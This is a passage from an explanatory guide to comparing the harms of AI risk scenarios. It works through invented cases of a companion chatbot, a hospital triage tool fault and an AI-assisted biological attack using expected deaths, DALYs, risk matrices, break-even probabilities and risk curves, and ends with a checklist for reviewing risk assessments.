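The reply depends on that "if", which may not hold. The regulator may have stopped the surveillance because the law required it, without thinking the surveillance was worse than 5 deaths. A later decision might also contradict the first two, and then no set of weights would fit all three.

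A forced choice between two harms does not necessarily show that a common scale exists. Suppose officials cannot decide between preventing 5 deaths and stopping the surveillance of 6,000 people. If they thought the two were exactly equal, adding 500 people to the surveillance should make them choose to stop it. If they still cannot decide, they do not regard the harms as equal, and they do not regard either as worse. They may have to pick one anyway, but their choice will not reveal a precise rate for trading deaths against surveillance.

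The reply therefore shows that leaving out weights does not make a decision neutral, but it does not prove that rights and lives can be measured on one scale. An assessor can respect both sides by stating what each choice would give up. If the chatbot company chooses local storage over session limits, it prevents 50,000 leaks and accepts 1,000 more episodes of severe depression. Board members who reject any exchange rate between privacy and mental health can still discuss whether to accept that outcome.

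They should have this discussion before they know which option is cheapest. Gasiola and colleagues warn of "risk hacking", in which companies choose whichever method of measuring risk puts their product in a lower class. Companies could manipulate weights in the same way. A company that wants to avoid session limits because they reduce revenue could raise the weight on privacy until local storage scores best, then present the result as concern for its users' rights. A regulator could make this harder by requiring companies to record their weights, and the range of harm behind each one, before they score the options.

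## Comparing three scenarios from start to finish

An assessor who has settled the measures and weights in advance can apply them all to the companion chatbot (A), the triage tool (B) and the biological attack (C). The table shows the expected harm from each in one year, with the calculations.

| Measure | A. Chatbot | B. Triage tool | C. Attack | Worst first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.1 × 40 = 4 | 0.0001 × 100,000 = 10 | A and C tie, then B |
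| Fatality-weighted injuries (a serious injury or illness = 0.1 deaths) | 1 × 10 = 10 | 0.1 × (40 + 400 × 0.1) = 8 | 0.0001 × (100,000 + 300,000 × 0.1) = 13 | C, A, B |
| DALYs | 10 × 45 + 2,000 × 0.658 × 0.5 = 1,108 | 0.1 × (40 × 12 + 400 × 0.3 × 1) = 60 | 0.0001 × (100,000 × 38 + 300,000 × 0.2 × 0.5) = 383 | A, C, B |
| Deaths with an exponent of 1.2 | 10 × 1^1.2 = 10 | 0.1 × 40^1.2 = 8.4 | 0.0001 × 100,000^1.2 = 100 | C, A, B |
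| Risk level, from 0 to 9 | 4 | 5 | 5 | B and C tie, then A |
| More than 50 people killed or seriously injured in one incident? | No | Yes | Yes | B and C pass, A does not |

The DALY row is based on assumed losses of 45 years of life per death in A, 12 in B and 38 in C. Each illness in C is assumed to have a disability weight of 0.2 and to last half a year. With the rounder figures from the earlier comparison of deaths and life years (50, 10 and 40), the totals would be 1,158 for A, 52 for B and 403 for C.

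Each scenario comes first in at least one row, alone or in a tie.

### Why the order changes

A and C tie on expected deaths because that measure counts only deaths. Fatality-weighted injuries also include the attack's 300,000 nonfatal illnesses, which add 3 to C's total. A's total stays the same because neither of the first two rows counts its depression. Counting each episode of depression as even 1/667 of a death would add 3 to A's total, making it equal to C's at 13.

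Measured in DALYs, A causes by far the most harm. Depression accounts for 658 of its 1,108 DALYs, but even without depression A would exceed C, by 450 to 383, because A's victims are younger. Illness adds almost nothing to C's total. A death in C counts as 38 DALYs and an illness as 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1, so one death now equals 380 illnesses, compared with 10 before. B falls from just behind the others to far behind them because its victims have fewer years of life left.

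The exponent of 1.2 raises C to ten times A's score, and the score again leaves out the survivors. The result depends on how the assessor groups the deaths. The suicides happen one at a time, so the table treats them as ten events with one death each, which the exponent doesn't change. Treating the chatbot as a single event that kills 10 people would give 10^1.2 = 15.8. A slightly higher exponent of 1.25 would raise B to 10.1 and put it ahead of A.

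The last row ignores likelihood, so B would still pass if the fault had a one in a million chance of happening. A would fail even with 10,000 suicides, because they would not belong to one incident. (The row borrows only the headcount from California's law, which would exclude B on other grounds.)

### How B reaches the top of a risk matrix

Scenario B ranks last in the first four rows but ties for first on risk level. The part of Wisakanto and colleagues' matrix covering the three scenarios shows why.

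| Likelihood in the year | 1 or more deaths | 20 or more deaths | 40,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 up to certain | 4 (A) | 5 (B) | 8 |
| 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 3 | 5 (C) |
| 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

A is ten times as likely as B, but both fall in the top likelihood band, so the matrix treats them as equally likely. B kills four times as many people if it happens, which is enough to put it a severity level higher. The matrix therefore reflects only the smaller of the two differences.

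C is a 5 only because its estimate, 1 in 10,000, is exactly the lower limit of the matrix's higher band. If the assessor had estimated 1 in 10,001, C would be a 4 and tie with A. When members of a team still disagree after comparing their reasons, Wisakanto and colleagues keep the highest estimate, so one person's 1 in 9,000 would be used instead of another's 1 in 11,000. That is a reasonable precaution for a single scenario, but in a comparison it pushes up the rating of whichever scenario people disagree about most. B is also on the edge of a band, but it gets a 5 on either side.

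The matrix also leaves out A's depression because the severity table has no row for illness. An assessor could convert the depression into deaths at the rate implied by the DALY row, where A's 1,108 DALYs equal about 25 deaths, each with 45 years of life lost. That would put A above the 20-death boundary and raise it to risk level 5, so all three scenarios would tie.

Wisakanto and colleagues recognise that a single number for a whole system loses critical information. Their report card still gives the highest risk level found anywhere in the assessment, which is the same whether a system has one scenario at level 5 or thirty. The card also shows the number of scenarios in each cell, which a reader should look at first.

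### How likely would the attack have to be?

The probability of C is the least certain number in the comparison. The next table varies it tenfold in each direction.

| Measure | C at 1 in 100,000 | C at 1 in 10,000 | C at 1 in 1,000 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 1 | 10 | 100 | 10 | 4 |
| Fatality-weighted injuries | 1.3 | 13 | 130 | 10 | 8 |
| DALYs | 38 | 383 | 3,830 | 1,108 | 60 |
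| Deaths with an exponent of 1.2 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10 | 8.4 |
| Risk level | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Within this range, C can be either the worst or the least bad of the three scenarios on every measure except the exponent. C's exponent never falls below A's.

A break-even calculation is often more useful than a range. It finds the value at which two scenarios are equally bad:

break-even probability = expected harm from A ÷ harm from C if it happens

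In DALYs, C is worse than A if the probability of the attack is above 1,108 ÷ 3,830,000 = 0.00029, or about 1 in 3,500. The same calculation for B gives a threshold of about 1 in 64,000. Experts who could not defend an exact probability for the attack may still agree that it is below 1 in 3,500, which is enough to rank A as worse than C in DALYs.

Break-even values also show which inputs could change the ranking and which could not. Each illness in C would have to last 121 years for C to match A through illnesses alone, so better data on recovery times cannot change the order. But the order would change if further research showed that the chatbot caused only a third of the suicides and depression in A, because A's total would then fall to 369 DALYs, just below C's.

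The assessor also needs to state whether 1 in 10,000 is a middle estimate or an average. If the three probabilities in the table are equally plausible, their average is 0.00037, or about 1 in 2,700, because the highest one makes up most of the sum. At that probability, C's expected harm rises to 1,417 DALYs, which is more than A's. Two assessors with the same beliefs about the attack could therefore rank the scenarios differently if one used the middle value and the other used the average.

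The scenarios also use different baselines, since A includes only extra deaths while C includes every death from an attack in which AI helped. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reports that developers increasingly assess the risk a model adds, called marginal risk, but measure it from different baselines. Suppose the yearly chance of the attack is 6 in 100,000 with no AI, 9 in 100,000 with the models already on the market, and 10 in 100,000 once a new model is released. Compared with no AI, C adds 4 expected deaths and 153 DALYs. Compared with existing models, it adds 1 expected death and 38 DALYs, which puts it below the triage tool. A fair comparison would also require estimating how many of A's users would otherwise have used another company's chatbot.

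### Ranges, curves and separate measures

Single scores have become popular. In *Summarizing Risk Using Risk Measures and Risk Indices*, MacKenzie (2015) counted 980 Google Scholar results for "risk index" for 2001 and 4,460 for 2011. A single score is fine when every reasonable choice gives the same ranking. The ranking of the three scenarios depends on which choices are made, so an assessor has to report more than one score, and what to add depends on why the rankings differ.

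**A range** suits a dispute about facts. If people accept DALYs but disagree about the probability of the attack, the assessor can report "383, plausibly 38 to 3,830" for scenario C, along with the break-even probability of 1 in 3,500.

**A curve** is useful when people disagree about how much the size of a disaster matters. Kaplan and Garrick wrote that "a single number is not a big enough concept" to communicate risk, so they plotted the probability of exceeding each level of damage. Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, likewise describes a risk by the probability distribution of its outcomes. TU Delft's *Probabilistic Risk Analysis* shows how to build the curve. The assessor lists the scenarios from least to most harmful, then adds up their likelihoods, starting with the most harmful. If each suicide counts as an event, the curve for the three scenarios is a staircase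 with three steps.

| Deaths in one event | Expected events per year |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | 0.0001 + 0.1 + 10 = 10.1001 |
| 40 or more | 0.0001 + 0.1 = 0.1001 |
| 100,000 or more | 0.0001 |

Adding the curve's frequencies for every number of deaths from 1 to 100,000 gives 24, the total expected deaths for all three scenarios (10 + 4 + 10). This single number can therefore be calculated from the curve, which also shows how much of the total comes from rare disasters.

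Kaplan and Garrick also drew a family of curves to show uncertainty. If the chance of the attack is anywhere from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the curves almost coincide up to 40 deaths and then spread out across a hundredfold range. A reader who cares mostly about ordinary accidents can see that the uncertainty about the attack hardly affects the risks they care about.

Regulators of dangerous industries draw limits on such charts. Nicholls (2020) explains that the acceptable frequency usually falls as the number of deaths rises. The slope of the limit is a value judgement. Britain's workplace safety regulator, HSE, wrote *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* for inspectors of chemical sites and has since withdrawn it. The guidance assumed a slope of −1 on a chart with logarithmic scales, so an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer. This gives disasters no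 weight beyond their expected deaths. A slope of −1.2 would match the exponent in the comparison table. HSE told inspectors to rely on expected deaths because research had questioned explicit extra weights for large accidents. It also told them to treat the results as indications rather than absolute values.

The published limits cover all hazards together, as Nicholls points out, so testing scenarios one at a time misuses them. Suppose accidents that kill ten or more people must be rarer than 1 in 1,000 a year. If a site has 20 such scenarios, each with a 1 in 1,100 chance a year, every scenario passes, but their combined frequency is about 18 times the limit.

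**Separate measures** are useful when people disagree about values. A reader who refuses to trade depression against deaths needs to see the two reported separately, because a wider range around 1,108 DALYs still combines them.

| Expected in one year | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| Serious physical injuries and illnesses | 0 | 40 | 30 |
| Six-month episodes of severe depression | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |

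B ranks highest for physical injuries and illnesses, which none of the totals showed. The table also shows zeros for depression in B and C, which would be hard to notice from totals alone. These zeros look suspicious, since people who survive an attack often become depressed too. If all 300,000 survivors in C had an episode like those in A, this would add about 10 DALYs to C's expected total of 383, so the omission does not change the ranking here.

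Kaplan and Garrick also kept different kinds of damage separate when they could. They reproduce a table for a train carrying spent nuclear fuel, with numbers of people down one side and radiation doses along the other. The chance per shipment is about 1 in 85,000 that at least one person receives the smallest listed dose, and about 1 in 380,000 that at least 1,000 people receive a thousand times that dose. A table this detailed can become too large for most board members to read, since three kinds of harm with six levels each would need 216 cells.

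### What still prevents such comparisons with real scenarios

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) explains why real scenarios lack the exact numbers given in these invented ones. The paper draws on a workshop with 22 experts and covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and some ways of losing control of AI. Of the three scenarios here, it covers only the attack.

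Many published scenarios include no probabilities. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps how six kinds of catastrophe could unfold, including the release of a biological weapon made with AI's help. Such a map can show where to put a safeguard, but readers can't use it to rank the six catastrophes.

Some teams that add numbers to their risk models use event trees, which branch forward from a first failure. Others use Bayesian networks, which represent how each factor changes the probability of the next. According to Jackson and colleagues, there is no consensus on which structure suits which risk, and two teams that model the same scenario differently may be unable to compare their results.

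Most of these models also assume that the steps of an attack are independent. Suppose an attack has four steps and attackers have a 1 in 10 chance of succeeding at each. If the steps are independent, the chance that the whole attack succeeds is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 10,000, the figure for C. But an AI model that can get someone through the first step can probably help with the others. If success at the first step raises the chance at each later step to 1 in 2, the result is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 1 in 80. That is 125 times higher, a much larger change than the tenfold range produced. Modelling the connections takes a lot of work, because five factors have 10 pairs to consider and ten factors have 45.

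The data are poor even for cyberattacks, where there is the most experience. Jackson and colleagues report that estimates of damage differ widely between sources, and the usual databases of software vulnerabilities rarely record whether AI played a part. As attackers adopt AI for ordinary work, it also becomes harder to observe the baseline of what they could do without it, so researchers may have to recruit volunteers and measure how much AI helps them.

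Experts can fill some of the gaps, but few people know both AI and, for example, virology. Some teams therefore use language models as simulated experts. This is cheap, and some of the results correlate well with human estimates, but it is circular because the estimates come from the same kind of system that the team is assessing.

A risk model can include only some of the ways that harm could happen, so workshop participants thought many current estimates might be lower bounds. A lower bound is still useful for finding the largest known danger, but it cannot show that a system's risk is below a safety limit. Comparisons are also distorted when one estimate leaves out more than another. If assessors have found nearly every way the triage tool in B can fail but only a third of the ways to carry out the attack in C, C's total is further below its true value than B's.

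Decades ago, critics of nuclear risk studies also complained that the list of accident scenarios was incomplete. Kaplan and Garrick replied that assessors should add an "other" category and estimate its probability as they would for any other category. They noted that assessors always have one piece of evidence for this estimate, which is that no unlisted kind of accident has happened yet, since it would have been added to the list. This evidence is strong for a machine that has run unchanged for thirty years but weak for an AI model released last month.

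Assessors cannot check the results for catastrophes against experience, because the catastrophes have not occurred, but they can test parts of a risk model. If volunteers with an AI model succeed at one step of a laboratory task 30 percent of the time and the risk model assumed 5 percent, the 5 percent figure is wrong regardless of the overall result. Assessors can also vary the inputs within plausible limits, and Jackson and colleagues warn that doing so sometimes changes the conclusions a great deal.

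Their most practical suggestion is to build several risk models and see where they agree. Suppose one model estimates that screening orders for synthetic DNA would prevent 3 deaths a year and that a chatbot filter would prevent 1, while another model estimates 30 and 10. The estimates differ tenfold, but screening ranks first in both models, so a government that can afford only one measure would choose screening. The ranking can't show whether screening is worth its cost or whether the risk exceeds a legal limit, because both depend on the size of the risk. Two models that rely on the same benchmark scores or experts may also agree only because they contain the same mistake.

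### A checklist for judging someone else's assessment

1. **Who is missing from the measure?** List the people the scenario harms, then check which of them the total includes. Survivors and people with mental illness are the most common omissions.
2. **Can you redo the sum?** The assessment should give likelihood and severity separately, with units and a period.
3. **Do all the scenarios have the same baseline?** Extra deaths in one row and total deaths in another are not comparable.
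4. **What does "serious" mean in each row?** Look for a definition that two hospitals would apply in the same way.
5. **How near is each scenario to a boundary?** Move the estimate slightly and see whether the level changes. Do the same for the grouping of deaths into incidents.
6. **What would reverse the top two?** Ask for the break-even value of the most uncertain input, then judge whether that value is plausible.
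7. **Is the main probability a middle estimate or an average?** The two can differ several times over when the range is wide.
8. **Did the assessor treat the steps as independent?** A very small probability often comes from multiplying several moderate ones.
9. **Is the total an estimate or a lower bound?** Look for an allowance for scenarios that nobody listed, and be wary of any claim of safety that has none.
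10. **Does a quoted threshold match its source?** Even Jackson and colleagues describe California's test in a footnote as more than 50 deaths, leaving out serious injuries. Under their wording, the triage fault, with 40 deaths and 400 injuries, would fail a test that it passes easily on the law's own headcount.
11. **When did the assessor choose the weights?** Ask for a dated record from before the results came in.
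12. **Who checked the work, and what would make them revise it?** The checker should not also be selling services to the developer. A new model, a new kind of attack or a failed assumption should prompt an update without waiting for the annual review.
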